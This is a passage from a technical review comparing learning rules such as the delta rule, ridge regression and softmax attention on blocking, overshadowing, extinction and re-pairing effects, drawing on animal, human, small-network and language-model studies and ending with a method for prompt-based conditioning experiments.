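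Similar cues also reduced blocking. When Qiao made the test cues more alike, raising the similarity between their keys from 0.22 to 0.55, the DeltaNet summation index dropped from 0.259 to 0.170. The same problem would arise in any test with words, because a network may give related words similar keys.

### Overshadowing

Overshadowing needs no earlier training with A. Under the delta rule, A and B share the error from the first trial, and learning stops once their combined strength matches the outcome. With two equally noticeable cues, a learning rate of 0.3 and eight trials, B's strength reaches 0.50 in the compound and 0.94 when trained alone, a ratio of 0.53. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives B 0.47 in the compound and 0.89 alone, also a ratio of 0.53, so an overshadowing test can't distinguish these two rules either.

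Qiao simulated a less equal case, in which A was three times as intense as B and the learning rate was 0.1. On the first compound trial, with an error of 1, A gains 0.3 and B gains 0.1. The learner's prediction is the sum of each cue's strength times its intensity, so on the next trial it is 3 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. No error remains, so B stays at 0.1. After twelve trials on its own, B would have reached 0.72, so the ratio of the two strengths is about 0.14.

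Qiao's simulations gave a ratio of 0.135 for the delta rule, 0.990 for contiguity and 1.000 for softmax. All three figures come from running the formulas on chosen vectors, not from trained networks.

The delta rule also predicts no overshadowing after one trial, because when the learner expects nothing, B gains as much in a compound as it does alone. With further training, if the cues are equally noticeable, the ratio of B's strength in a compound to its strength alone should fall towards one half. But in *Cue Competition and Incidental Learning*, Schmidt and De Houwer cite work in which rats showed less overshadowing after extended training. They also cite evidence of less overshadowing in rats when trials came close together or when the cue predicted the outcome only weakly.

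An experimenter who compares a blocked cue with a cue trained alone could mistake overshadowing for blocking. In one experiment by Maes and colleagues, rats responded very little to a light that had accompanied a sound, whether their earlier training had used that sound or a different one. The researchers concluded that the sound had overshadowed the light equally in both groups.

### Backward blocking

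Backward blocking reverses the two training phases. The learner first sees AB with the outcome, then A alone with the outcome. This tests whether the learner revises what it learned about B even though B is absent throughout the second phase.

The delta rule does not update absent cues, so B keeps the strength of 0.50 it gained in the first phase. If the representations of A and B overlap, B even gains strength, because part of each update to A also applies to B. In Qiao's simulations, B rose from 0.50 to 0.64 when the similarity between the cues was 0.3, and to 0.78 when it was 0.6.

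Ridge regression lowers B's strength. After eight compound trials, B has a strength of 8/17, or 0.47. Adding eight trials with A alone gives the same sixteen trials as in forward blocking, in a different order. Ridge regression ignores order, so B falls to the same strength as it has there, 8/89, or 0.09. With a smaller penalty of 0.001, the effect is almost total, and B falls from 0.49997 to 0.00012.

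Dayan and Kakade (2001), in *Explaining Away in Weight Space*, explain this fall with the Kalman filter, a Bayesian method. Trials with both cues link the filter's estimates of the two strengths, so a later rise in one estimate lowers the other. Statisticians call this explaining away, because evidence for one cause makes another less likely.

Dayan and Kakade simulated twenty trials in which a light and a sound together preceded a reward, then twenty in which the light alone did. The strengths of both cues grew towards 0.5 in the first phase. In the second, the light's strength rose towards 1 and the sound's fell towards 0, with a sharp change on the first trial without the sound. Backward blocking disappears if the filter leaves out the links between cues, an approximation that Richard Sutton had proposed.

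Error correction can also produce backward blocking without a full Bayesian calculation. Van Hamme and Wasserman (1994), in *Cue Competition in Causality Judgments*, revised the Rescorla–Wagner rule so that it also changes the strengths of relevant but absent cues. An absent cue gets a negative learning rate, so an error that raises A lowers B when B is absent. Suppose that rate is −0.1, and A and B both start the second phase at 0.50. On the first trial with A alone, the error is 0.50, so A gains 0.15 and B loses 0.05. After eight such trials, B has fallen to 0.34.

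The next table shows the results of applying each rule to equally noticeable cues with no overlap, using eight trials per phase. The learning rate is 0.3, the ridge penalty is 1, and the revised delta rule uses −0.1 for absent cues.

| Rule | Forward blocking index | B's strength in a compound, relative to B alone | B before and after A's solo trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contiguity | 0 | 1 | 8 → 8 |
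| Delta rule | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Revised delta rule | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.50 → 0.34 |
| Ridge regression | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.47 → 0.09 |
| Softmax attention, without position information | 0 | 1 | 1 → 1 |

Forward blocking without backward blocking therefore suggests the ordinary delta rule. If both effects appear, they suggest either a batch estimator or a rule that updates absent cues, and their relative sizes may help distinguish the two. Qiao tested backward blocking only in the formulas, so whether trained DeltaNet and least-squares networks would differ in this way is unknown.

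Evidence from animals is not conclusive for either rule. Dayan and Kakade describe backward blocking as robust in people but note that some animal experiments do not show it. They suggest that some animals may lack the brain connections needed to track how the strengths of different cues relate. Without those connections, Dayan and Kakade's model reduces to the ordinary delta rule.

### Failed replications in rats and mice

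Researchers have reported forward blocking in rats, rabbits, honeybees, snails and people. But in 2016, Maes and colleagues published fifteen experiments with rats and mice, none of which found a significant effect. These were all the animal blocking studies that the senior researcher, Tom Beckers, had run or supervised since 2004, except two early ones, which had also failed but were missing crucial details. The set therefore avoids the usual bias toward publishing successes over failures.

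Some of the fifteen experiments measured how much a cue for shock interrupted an animal's work for food or sugar water, and others measured how often rats checked a food tray. The last experiment was an exact replication of a published success, with sixty rats and a preregistered plan. The original study had found a large effect, and the replication had a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting one of that size, but it found no sign of blocking. The combined data from all fifteen experiments were nearly eight times as likely if blocking was absent as if it was present.

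Soto (2017) replied that newer theories of learning predict weak blocking, or none, when the two cues are of the same sensory type, such as two sounds. *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, the group's answer to Soto, acknowledges that ten of the fifteen experiments had used such cues. Soto's explanation doesn't apply to the exact replication, which used sounds to block a light. But even the control rats in that experiment barely responded to the light, so blocking could have lowered responding only slightly.

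Blocking also depends on the amount of training with A. In the mouse experiments of *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking*, a visual cue blocked another cue after 200 first-phase trials but not after 80. The paper adds that the response to a visual cue may reach its maximum before the cue becomes an effective blocker. An experimenter who stops training as soon as the response to A levels off may therefore stop too early.

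Maes and colleagues accept that blocking is real, but conclude that it depends on conditions nobody yet understands well enough to guarantee the effect. This weakens any argument that a learner must show blocking to count as animal-like. It does not affect the algebra of the delta rule, under which a learner with separate representations for A and B has to block.

### Blocking in people

Experiments with people often use invented cases of illness. In *Evidence of absence*, participants play a hospital inspector who has to find out which foods cause food poisoning. One food makes a patient ill when eaten alone, and again when eaten with a second food. Other foods appear only in pairs and serve as controls. Participants rate each food from 1 (completely safe) to 9 (completely dangerous). Blocking means that they rate the second food as safer than a control food.

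Their ratings depend heavily on how they assume causes combine. Suppose two harmful foods together make a patient twice as ill as one. If adding a second food to a harmful one makes the patient no worse, the second food is probably harmless. But if patients can only be ill or well, the second food could be harmful without making a visible difference. In *Forward and backward blocking of causal judgment is enhanced by additivity*, Lovibond, Been and colleagues found weak forward blocking and no backward blocking in an ordinary allergy task. Both kinds of blocking were strong after participants had learned that effects add up.

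The same assumption affected people's reactions to real electric shocks. In *Backward and forward blocking in human electrodermal conditioning*, coloured cues signalled a shock. People showed blocking if the instructions had suggested that two shock signals together would bring a double shock, but not if they had been told that two signals would bring the usual single shock.

*Outcome additivity and outcome maximality influence cue competition in human causal learning* reports that learning about additivity after the blocking trials had much the same effect on forward blocking as learning about it beforehand. This is hard to explain with a delta rule, because after the trials a delta-rule learner has only its final associative strengths and no record of the trials to reinterpret. The result fits better with people remembering what happened and reasoning about it.

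Schmidt and De Houwer tested whether blocking appears when people are not trying to learn. Participants pressed keys to identify the colour of a word or shape on a screen. Each word or shape usually came in one colour, but the instructions did not mention this. Participants responded faster and more accurately when the colour was the usual one, so they had picked up the pattern. Two large online studies found no sign of overshadowing or blocking under these conditions. Both appeared when the instructions told participants to learn which words or shapes went with which colours. Schmidt and De Houwer conclude that people learn about the blocked cue anyway and then discount it through deliberate reasoning.

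In *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning*, Nazlı, Ferrari and colleagues found a different result with pairs of pictures. Participants sorted the second picture in each pair as electronic or not, without knowing that the first picture predicted it. They showed backward blocking but not forward blocking. None of the rules in the table predicts this combination, and ridge regression predicts equal forward and backward blocking. The result also counts against an explanation based only on attention, since A and B should receive equal attention while they appear together in the first phase. People may not need deliberate reasoning to revise their view of an absent cue. Nazlı and colleagues cite evidence that eight-month-old infants make such revisions.

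The timing of questions can affect whether blocking occurs. *Contrasting associative and statistical theories of contingency judgments* describes experiments in which one cue preceded two outcomes. Blocking occurred when participants only watched, but not when they predicted each outcome separately before seeing it. The researchers suggest that the questions led people to keep track of the two outcomes separately. Asking a language model for a prediction on every trial could similarly affect whether it shows blocking.

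The human evidence therefore gives only limited support to the idea that blocking comes from an automatic prediction-error process. It more strongly supports the claim that people's judgements of one cue depend on what they know about the cues presented with it. A language model could have learned to judge cues this way from human writing, which would make it hard to tell from behaviour alone whether its blocking came from a learning rule or from reasoning about causes.

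### Blicket detectors

The closest tests on language models use a task from research on children, in which participants work out which objects are "blickets". A machine called a blicket detector lights up or plays music when a blicket is placed on it. Because the word is invented, participants can't rely on what they already know about the objects.

Experimenters can use the detector to test for backward blocking. Suppose any blicket sets it off and nothing else does, and each object has a 20 per cent chance of being a blicket. When objects A and B set it off together, at least one must be a blicket, and the probability that B is one rises to 0.2/0.36, or 56 per cent. If A then sets it off alone, A must be a blicket, which fully explains the earlier result, so the probability for B returns to 20 per cent.

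The size of this drop depends on how common blickets are. If each object had an 80 per cent chance of being a blicket, the probability that B is one would be 83 per cent after the first demonstration and 80 per cent after the second. A perfect reasoner would then show almost no backward blocking. The order of the demonstrations makes no difference in either case, so the calculation predicts equal forward and backward blocking.

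*Cue Competition Effects and Young Children's Causal and Counterfactual Inferences* (McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues, 2009) found equal levels of forward and backward blocking in children aged five and six, but no competition between cues in four-year-olds. The older children's results are consistent with considering all the evidence together, although the study measured only their judgements, not the process behind them.

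Most blicket studies of language models have instead tested whether the model can work out the machine's rule. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) gave the early models GPT-3 and PaLM written descriptions of objects placed on two machines. The models had to identify the blickets and decide whether the machine needed one blicket or a combination to start. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), which discusses this line of research, reports that large language models struggled to find the causal structure.

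More recent work lets models choose which objects to try. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), the detector responded either to any one blicket or only to all of them together. Models with less confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits one's current guess, solved the task more often. A prompt to think in opposites improved the average results of models that reason before answering, but helped other models much less. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites another benchmark, by Dhole, which tested smaller language models. The larger ones among them did better, but the models were still far from flexible in revising their hypotheses.

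These scores show how well a model explores and finds the right answer, but they don't measure blocking. When a model chooses its own tests, the number and order of trials with A alone and with AB vary from run to run. The studies also don't compare B with the same cue in a control group whose earlier or later training involved C.

*Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) studied a simpler kind of learning, in which models learned pairs of items from a prompt. It examined how the models' internal representations changed and how the new pairs competed with associations from training. This competition differs from blocking, which requires two cues on the same trial that could each account for the outcome.

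No published experiment appears to have isolated forward or backward blocking in a large pretrained language model. If such a model behaves like a batch estimator, it should show both effects at similar strengths. If it behaves like an ordinary delta learner, it should show only forward blocking. A fair test would need outcomes that can add up, such as points or degrees of illness, because with a yes-or-no outcome even a careful reasoner could have good reason not to rule out B as a cause.

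## Extinction, re-pairing and the return of old associations

Blocking and overshadowing tests use two cues at once. Feedback often changes more simply, when a single cue's outcome stops or is replaced by another. For example, food may stop following a metronome, or a user may move a deadline from Monday to Thursday.

In extinction, the experimenter repeatedly presents the cue without the outcome, and the learned response declines. In re-pairing, the experimenter pairs the cue with a new outcome. In both cases, the learner may lose the old association, or may keep it but stop acting on it. If the learner keeps it, the old response can return.

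### Extinction in animals

Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a missing outcome produces a negative error, which lowers the cue's strength. After enough of these trials, the strength reaches zero and nothing remains of the original learning. *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017) reports that researchers widely regard this prediction as wrong and calls it the rule's main weakness.

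An extinguished response can return without any new pairing of cue and outcome. In spontaneous recovery, the passage of time is sometimes enough. In reinstatement, the response returns after the animal receives the outcome without the cue. In renewal, it returns when the animal leaves the context in which extinction took place. Animals also often relearn an extinguished association faster than they first learned it. Mark Bouton's 2004 review, *Context and behavioral processes in extinction*, which Qiao cites, explains such findings by proposing that extinction adds a second memory, which depends on context and competes with the original one.

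The simplest renewal experiment is called ABA, after the order of its contexts. As *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes it, one group of rats learns to fear a cue in context A, undergoes extinction in context B and returns to A for the test. A control group stays in the same context throughout. In an experiment by Bouton and Ricker, the contexts differed in their floor bars, wall decoration, smell and arrangement of levers and food cups.

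*Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* notes that researchers have found renewal in people, rodents and pigeons, with both rewards and unpleasant outcomes. Renewal also matters for treatment, because exposure therapy relies on extinction and works less well after a change of context. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people who relapse when they return to places where they used to take a drug.

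### The latent-cause account

If extinction adds a second memory, something has to determine which memory applies. Gershman, Niv and colleagues proposed that animals infer latent causes, unobserved situations that would explain what they observe. When food suddenly stops following a sound, the animal may conclude that a new situation has begun. It then associates what it learns with the new situation, so the old association survives.

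Suppose food follows the sound on 95 per cent of trials in the old situation and 5 per cent in a new one, and the learner initially gives a 10 per cent probability that the situation has changed. One trial without food raises that probability to 68 per cent, and a second raises it to 98 per cent. The response could therefore drop sharply after two trials even if the learner's beliefs about the old situation stay the same.

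The theory implies that a sudden change protects the old association, while a gradual one might not. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013) tested this idea with three groups of animals. One group underwent ordinary extinction, with no more shocks after the tone. A second group received shocks after the tone less and less often, and a third received them more and more often. Only the gradual reduction prevented fear from returning, both after a delay and after a shock without the tone. The delta rule does not predict this advantage, since extra shocks during extinction should leave the animal with at least as much fear as ordinary extinction.

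Renewal alone is weaker evidence for latent causes, because a delta learner can produce some of it if the context counts as another cue. Suppose the sound and context A together precede food until each has a strength of 0.5. The sound is then extinguished in context B until the learner's prediction reaches zero. Each error lowers the strengths of the sound and context B equally, so the sound falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and context B from 0 to −0.25. Back in context A, the sound's 0.25 and the context's 0.5 add up to a response of 0.75.

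*A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* instead gives context no associative strength of its own, so context only changes the learner's belief about which situation applies. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025) finds considerable evidence both for latent-cause inference and for reinforcement learning, the family of error-correcting models that includes the delta rule. The animal findings therefore rule out simple erasure but are consistent with more than one alternative theory.

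### Extinction and relearning under three rules

Suppose a learner sees a cue with an outcome of 1 on eight trials, then sees the cue without the outcome on eight more. The table compares the delta rule at a learning rate of 0.3, a contiguity rule, and a learner that averages the outcomes of all trials that included the cue. A softmax attention layer behaves like the averaging learner if it gives every matching trial equal weight.

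| Learner | After 8 rewarded trials | After 1 unrewarded | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta rule | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Average over trials | 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Contiguity | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The delta learner multiplies its expectation by 0.7 on every unrewarded trial, so eight such trials reduce it from 0.942 to 0.054 (0.942 × 0.7⁸). The averaging learner divides eight rewards by sixteen trials and ends at 0.5. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives a similar value, 8/17, or 0.47. The contiguity learner stays at 8.

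A longer first phase makes the delta rule easier to distinguish from averaging. After 80 rewarded trials, the averaging learner's expectation takes 80 unrewarded trials to fall to a half, while the delta learner's takes two.

None of the three learners reproduces the fast relearning that animals show after extinction. One more rewarded trial brings the delta learner from 0.054 to 0.34, barely above the 0.30 that a new cue would reach. Qiao simulated the same comparison with ten trials in each phase and found that the old cue reached only 1.06 times the strength of a new one. The averaging learner does worse with an old cue than with a new one, since one more reward brings the old cue to 9/17, or 0.53, and would bring a new cue to 1. A contiguity learner responds strongly to the old cue, but only because extinction never weakened it.

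Training can leave a hidden advantage of this kind in a model's weights. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented facts, then on other material until it had partly forgotten them. Reteaching one of these facts took about 18 per cent fewer updates than teaching a new one. Because the experiment changed the model's weights, it doesn't show that a correction in a prompt leaves a similar advantage.

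### Extinction in trained networks

Qiao tested extinction in the small networks trained only to recall pairs. The networks received eight trials of a cue with its outcome, then eight of the same cue with an outcome of zero. The response fell by 94.2 per cent in softmax networks, 13.9 per cent in one-layer DeltaNet networks and at most 0.4 per cent in contiguity networks.

The softmax networks, which have no error term, therefore extinguished far more than the DeltaNet networks, which have one. Extinction might account for only part of DeltaNet's loss, since these networks lost 9.3 per cent when unrelated pairs replaced the extinction trials. But some of the effect was specific to the cue. In a test with two cues, the response to the extinguished cue fell by 10.5 per cent and the response to the other by 1.6 per cent.

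DeltaNet's loss is probably small because, as in the blocking tests, even a weak memory can produce an output in the right direction. The softmax result is also far from the 50 per cent that simple averaging predicts, so training must have taught these networks to use the stored trials more selectively.

The results depended heavily on the cues and the schedule. The main tests used cues built from a few separate features. When Qiao trained and tested softmax networks on cues that used every input feature, the networks lost only 3 to 5 per cent. With the original cues, DeltaNet's loss ranged from 3 to 33 per cent as the number of trials in each phase changed.

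A clear loss of response rules out learning by contiguity alone, provided that the loss is specific to the cue and not general forgetting. It does not show that the learner uses prediction error, because softmax showed the strongest extinction in these tests and does not learn by error correction.

### Re-pairing in trained networks

Re-pairing distinguishes these networks better, because the new outcome can either replace the old one or mix with it. Suppose a cue precedes outcome U on eight trials and an unrelated outcome W on the next eight. A delta learner with a rate of 0.3 keeps 0.7⁸, or 6 per cent, of the link to U. An averaging learner predicts an equal mix of U and W. A contiguity learner keeps the full link to U and adds an equally strong link to W.

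Qiao found that in trained one-layer networks with five trials per phase, DeltaNet kept 0.065 of the old association. Softmax kept 0.676 and contiguity 0.689, both close to the 0.71 similarity that an equal mixture of two unrelated vectors has to each of them. Inserting up to seven unrelated pairs before the test made almost no difference.

The DeltaNet figure is small, but it is well above the 0.3 per cent that should remain after five trials at the networks' average learning rate of 0.68. PH-attention, which also corrects errors, kept 0.356. A model that keeps a moderate amount of the old association may therefore still be correcting errors, although nearly complete replacement is strong evidence against simple averaging.

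Softmax networks lost almost all of a response when its outcome became zero (extinction), but retained much of the old outcome when a new one replaced it (re-pairing). Re-pairing is closer to a user's correction, because the user usually supplies a new answer as well as rejecting the old one.

### Renewal and spontaneous recovery in trained networks

Qiao also ran an ABA design, with one context vector during acquisition, another during extinction, and the first again at the test. A delta learner can appear to renew a response simply by adding the strengths of cue and context, as in the earlier example with the sound. To remove this effect, Qiao tested a new cue in each context and subtracted the response to that cue. In the example, the sound contributes 0.25 in both context A and context B, so the corrected measure shows no renewal.

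On this measure, softmax networks showed renewal of 38.8 per cent with one layer and 43.8 per cent with two. These networks still hold the acquisition trials, including the context, so a query that combines the cue with the first context can match those trials again. Of the 21 error-correcting networks, 18 showed no renewal beyond summation. The other three were among the networks that had extinguished most strongly, and one of them showed renewal of 85.8 per cent.

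Spontaneous recovery did not appear in any type of network. Qiao tested 60 networks after varying amounts of unrelated material. With two artefacts removed, the average rise was at most 0.29 per cent in any setting. In an animal experiment, time passes between extinction and the test. The nearest equivalent in a prompt is more text, which gave these networks no evidence that the old situation had returned.

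### Successive values in language models

Experiments on pretrained language models have mostly used a longer form of re-pairing, in which one key receives many values in turn. Memory researchers call it proactive interference when older values make newer ones harder to recall, and retroactive interference when newer values make older ones harder to recall.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates for up to 46 keys. In a short version, the key "visual art" takes the values Braque, Pollock, Basquiat and seascape in turn, mixed with updates for "tools" and "landform". The model must then give the current value of every key, so the right answer for visual art is seascape. The number of updates per key ranged from 3 to 400, and the same key never appeared twice in a row.

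Accuracy fell by about the same amount each time the number of updates doubled. Most models' accuracy approached zero within the tested range or was on course to do so. Earlier values also lower people's accuracy on similar tasks, but the decline levels off.

The main decline may partly reflect the difficulty of reporting 46 answers at once, and longer prompts alone cannot explain it. In one control, Wang and Sun kept all 46 keys and their updates, and changed only how many keys the model had to report. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when asked for two keys and scored below 5 per cent when asked for all 46.

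With few updates, wrong answers were usually values from just before the latest one. With more updates, they came from much further back. With the most updates, many answers had never appeared in the prompt, although the earliest values were still common among the errors.

Wang and Sun also inserted statements that earlier values were out of date or that the model should forget them, but these improved results only marginally. If the models inferred new situations as the latent-cause account describes, an explicit announcement should have been strong evidence that one had begun. However, the models may have understood the announcement and still failed to keep the old values out of their answers.

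### How each rule accounts for the decline

The ordinary delta rule does not predict that more updates make the latest value harder to recall. At a learning rate of 0.3, the latest value has a strength of 0.3, the one before it 0.21 and the one before that 0.147. Each update weakens all the older values, so the latest stays the strongest whether a key has had three values or 300.

Averaging does predict a decline, because each of n values gets a share of 1/n. But if all values had equal weight, a model would do no better than chance even with few updates. Softmax attention can also favour the current value by a fixed amount. In a simplified one-layer analysis, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, showed how the old values can still win together. If the current value has r times the weight of each of k old values, its share is:

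r / (r + k)

With r = 20, the share is 91 per cent against 2 old values, 50 per cent against 20, and 9 per cent against 200. On a logarithmic scale, most of this fall is close to a straight line, much like the one Wang and Sun measured. Real models have many layers, so the similarity does not show that this calculation produced Wang and Sun's results.

One result also fits the formula badly. When Wang and Sun gave all the updates for one key before moving on to the next, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a threshold and then dropped abruptly to almost zero. If the current value had a fixed advantage, accuracy would fall gradually in both arrangements.

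### First and latest values

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, compared the two kinds of interference directly. They gave each of 46 categories between 3 and 300 values in a mixed stream, then used the same stream to ask about the first value in each category and about the latest. This follows a classic memory design in which people learn a pair A–B and then a pair A–C.

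As the number of values rose from 3 to 300, average accuracy fell from 94 to 25 per cent for recall of the first value and from 94 to 3 per cent for recall of the latest. All 39 models had a lower score for the latest value when results from all the levels were combined. In comparable experiments with people, by contrast, new material usually disrupts recall of old material more than old material disrupts recall of new.

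The gap varied greatly between models. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. Larger models were better at recalling first values, but size did not reliably predict recall of the latest ones, although it had in Wang and Sun's earlier study. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the relationship was weaker in their sample because it included more models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

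The types of error also differed between the two questions. When asked for the first value, models gave no value in 51 per cent of errors and another value from the same category in 46 per cent. When asked for the latest value, they gave an earlier one from the same category in 56 per cent of errors. Values that had never appeared made up less than 1 per cent of errors in both cases, which conflicts with the many invented answers in the study by Wang and Sun.

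An advantage for the first value is strong evidence against both the delta rule and decay, because under either one the first value should be the weakest after many updates. Averaging without position information gives the first and latest values equal weight. The result fits softmax attention better if early positions receive extra weight. Chattaraj and Raj propose that they do, because every later token can attend to the earliest ones. They did not examine attention inside the models, so this remains a hypothesis.

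Both studies also told the models which value to find, whereas in a conditioning test the cue appears alone and the experimenter measures what the learner expects. A model that correctly reports the latest value may therefore be following the instruction without having weakened the older associations. Failure is more informative because it shows that old values can still interfere when the model has good reason to ignore them.

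### Old values and attention

Guo and colleagues studied this competition more closely with a simple task in which they reassigned one variable several times among unrelated lines. Of 333 wrong answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were old values of that variable. The model rarely failed on equally long prompts without reassignments.

These errors favoured the most recent old value, unlike the early-value errors that Chattaraj and Raj found. That value accounted for all 54 errors with two old values, 92 of 113 with four, and 72 of 164 with eight. The delta rule, decay, and softmax attention that gives nearby tokens more weight would each make more recent values stronger. The prompts in the two studies differed in several ways, and no experiment has yet shown which difference reverses the pattern.

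Measurements inside models help distinguish whether old associations are erased or compete with new ones. In dialogues about changing preferences, Guo and colleagues found that the final internal state of Qwen2.5-7B still contained the current value when the model answered with an old one. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the current value from that state. For these outdated answers, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 85 per cent, compared with no more than about 6 per cent for probes with shuffled labels.

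In the same model, the share of attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher on failed trials than on correct ones. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear difference on this measure. Replacing parts of failed runs with parts of successful ones gave more direct evidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the attention keys of the old values closed 49 per cent of the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers. Replacing the key of the current value made the error worse.

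Guo and colleagues then shifted attention from the old values to the current one without changing any weights. Accuracy rose from 16 to 95 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B and from 5 to 81 per cent in Mistral-7B. The procedure needed a program that already had information about which value was current, and a less flexible version barely helped Qwen2.5-14B. But the gains show that these models often had what they needed to answer correctly. Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, trained a very small transformer with a built-in mechanism that suppresses old entries. It recalled the latest value with 97 per cent accuracy at an interference depth of 10, a measure of how many outdated values compete with the current one. Without the mechanism, the same kind of network stayed below 18 per cent.

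Old values can also return when something in the prompt mentions them. In the preference dialogues, Guo and colleagues included a message that described an earlier choice as no longer current. Moving this message closer to the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of old-value answers from 15 to 37 per cent, even though the wording stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no old values in either position. The effect resembles reinstatement, where exposure to the old outcome brings back the old response, but a preference for nearby tokens could also explain it.

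Newer models have largely overcome the simple version of the problem. With 256 old values and a short chain of reasoning, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Google's Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Guo and colleagues found that models still failed on much harder records of 2,048 linked operations, such as parcels moving between warehouse slots. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although both answered all of them correctly when given only the final state. Each answer depended on a long chain of earlier moves, so the errors could come from mistakes in following that chain as well as from competition between old and current values.

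## How to run a conditioning experiment on a language model

A blocking experiment on a language model needs two prompts, one for the blocked group and one for the control group. Each prompt lists the group's training trials as lines of text and ends with the cue being tested, and the experimenter compares what the model predicts next. The same model can serve in both groups, and each test can start from a fresh copy of the prompt. This avoids a problem with testing rats, where each test without the outcome is also an extinction trial and can weaken the response being measured.

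### A worked blocking prompt

In this example, a machine gives points for the objects placed in it. Both prompts start with the sentence "Each line lists the objects in the machine and the points it paid." The object names are invented. Velk is cue A, misk is cue B, and tolb is the unrelated cue C, which appears only in the control prompt. A semicolon in the table marks a new line in the prompt.

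| Part | Blocked prompt | Control prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | fep: 4; gub: 4; fep, gub: 8; zind: 0 | fep: 4; gub: 4; fep, gub: 8; zind: 0 |
| Phase 1 | velk: 4; zind: 0; velk: 4; velk: 4; zind: 0; velk: 4 | tolb: 4; zind: 0; tolb: 4; tolb: 4; zind: 0; tolb: 4 |
| Phase 2 | velk, misk: 4; zind: 0; misk, velk: 4; velk, misk: 4; zind: 0; misk, velk: 4 | velk, misk: 4; zind: 0; misk, velk: 4; velk, misk: 4; zind: 0; misk, velk: 4 |
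| Test | misk: | misk: |

The opening shows that points add up, since fep and gub give 4 points each and 8 together. A careful reasoner needs to know this to rule out misk in the blocked prompt. In the control prompt, the 4 points could come from velk, from misk or from both. The zind lines show that the machine sometimes gives no points, so 4 is not always a safe guess.

If the model represents each name separately, the learning rules make specific predictions for these lists. At a learning rate of 0.3, the delta rule predicts 0.47 points for misk in the blocked prompt and 1.95 in the control prompt, which gives a blocking index of 0.76. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 predicts 0.55 and 1.78, which gives an index of 0.69. A learner that averages the outcomes of all trials with misk predicts 4 points in both prompts.

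The other designs need only small changes. Swapping the two phases tests backward blocking. To test extinction, the prompt has four lines of "velk: 4" followed by four of "velk: 0". To test re-pairing, the last four lines are "velk: 7" instead.

A single prompt can also hold both conditions, as in a blocking design that Fixman and colleagues simulated. After training with A alone, the learner sees AB and a second compound, CD, each with the outcome, and the experimenter compares B with D. When Fixman and colleagues made B more salient, they raised D's salience to match, so that overshadowing would affect both cues equally. Using one prompt removes any difference in length between the conditions, but it lets the model compare the two compounds directly, which may encourage explicit reasoning.

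### Scoring the answer

The outcomes are single digits so that most models can answer with one token. At the end of the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An experimenter who can read these probabilities needs to run each prompt only once and avoids the random error that comes from sampling answers. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), a study of training with rewards, uses this method in a game where the model answers A or B.

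Suppose that after the blocked prompt the model gives 0 a probability of 0.70 and 4 a probability of 0.30, for an expected misk score of 1.2 points. After the control prompt, it gives 0.25 to 0, 0.25 to 2 and 0.50 to 4, for an expected score of 2.5. The blocking index is 1 − 1.2/2.5, or 0.52. Using only the probability of 4 would lower the index to 0.40, because it ignores the probability given to 2.

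Experiments that re-pair a word with a new score need to record the model's probability for each score, as well as the expected score. If velk is paired with a score of 4 and later with 7, an expected score of 5.5 could come from a model that assigns equal probability to 4 and 7, or from one that predicts 5 or 6.

Some commercial models do not provide token probabilities, so the experimenter has to ask for a rating, for example from 0 (certainly no points) to 100 (certainly 4 points). Ratings are a weaker measure. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open-weight models with people on 13 cognitive tasks. The models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than people's stated confidence or the models' own token probabilities did. On a task that asked for a high or low bet on each answer, 37 of the 54 models always chose the same bet.

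Yes-or-no designs benefit from a third answer for cases the evidence doesn't settle. The text version of the blicket task in *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of reasoning problems, lets the model reply "undetermined". In its sample problem, a yellow metal sphere and a red metal cylinder together turn on a light, but no trial shows either object alone, so "undetermined" is the right answer for each. Without that option, even a model that detects the gap in the evidence has to guess yes or no, and the guess could look like blocking.

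### Controls and the errors they prevent

Both prompts above have sixteen training lines, so the test is on the seventeenth line in each. If the experimenter shortened the first phase to two velk trials, adding two filler lines at the start would keep the remaining lines in their original positions. Without the filler, a change in the answer could come from the test's position rather than the amount of training.

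Untrained test positions and a general bias towards one outcome can make an extinguished response appear to recover. Qiao tested small DeltaNet networks for spontaneous recovery by having them read unrelated pairs after extinction. The response to the extinguished cue appeared to recover by 8.11 per cent of its original size. However, some tests fell at positions the networks had not seen in training, and the networks generally favoured the outcome they had seen in the prompt, even for a new cue. When Qiao kept every test within the trained positions and compared the response with that to a never-presented cue, the largest average rise was 0.29 per cent.

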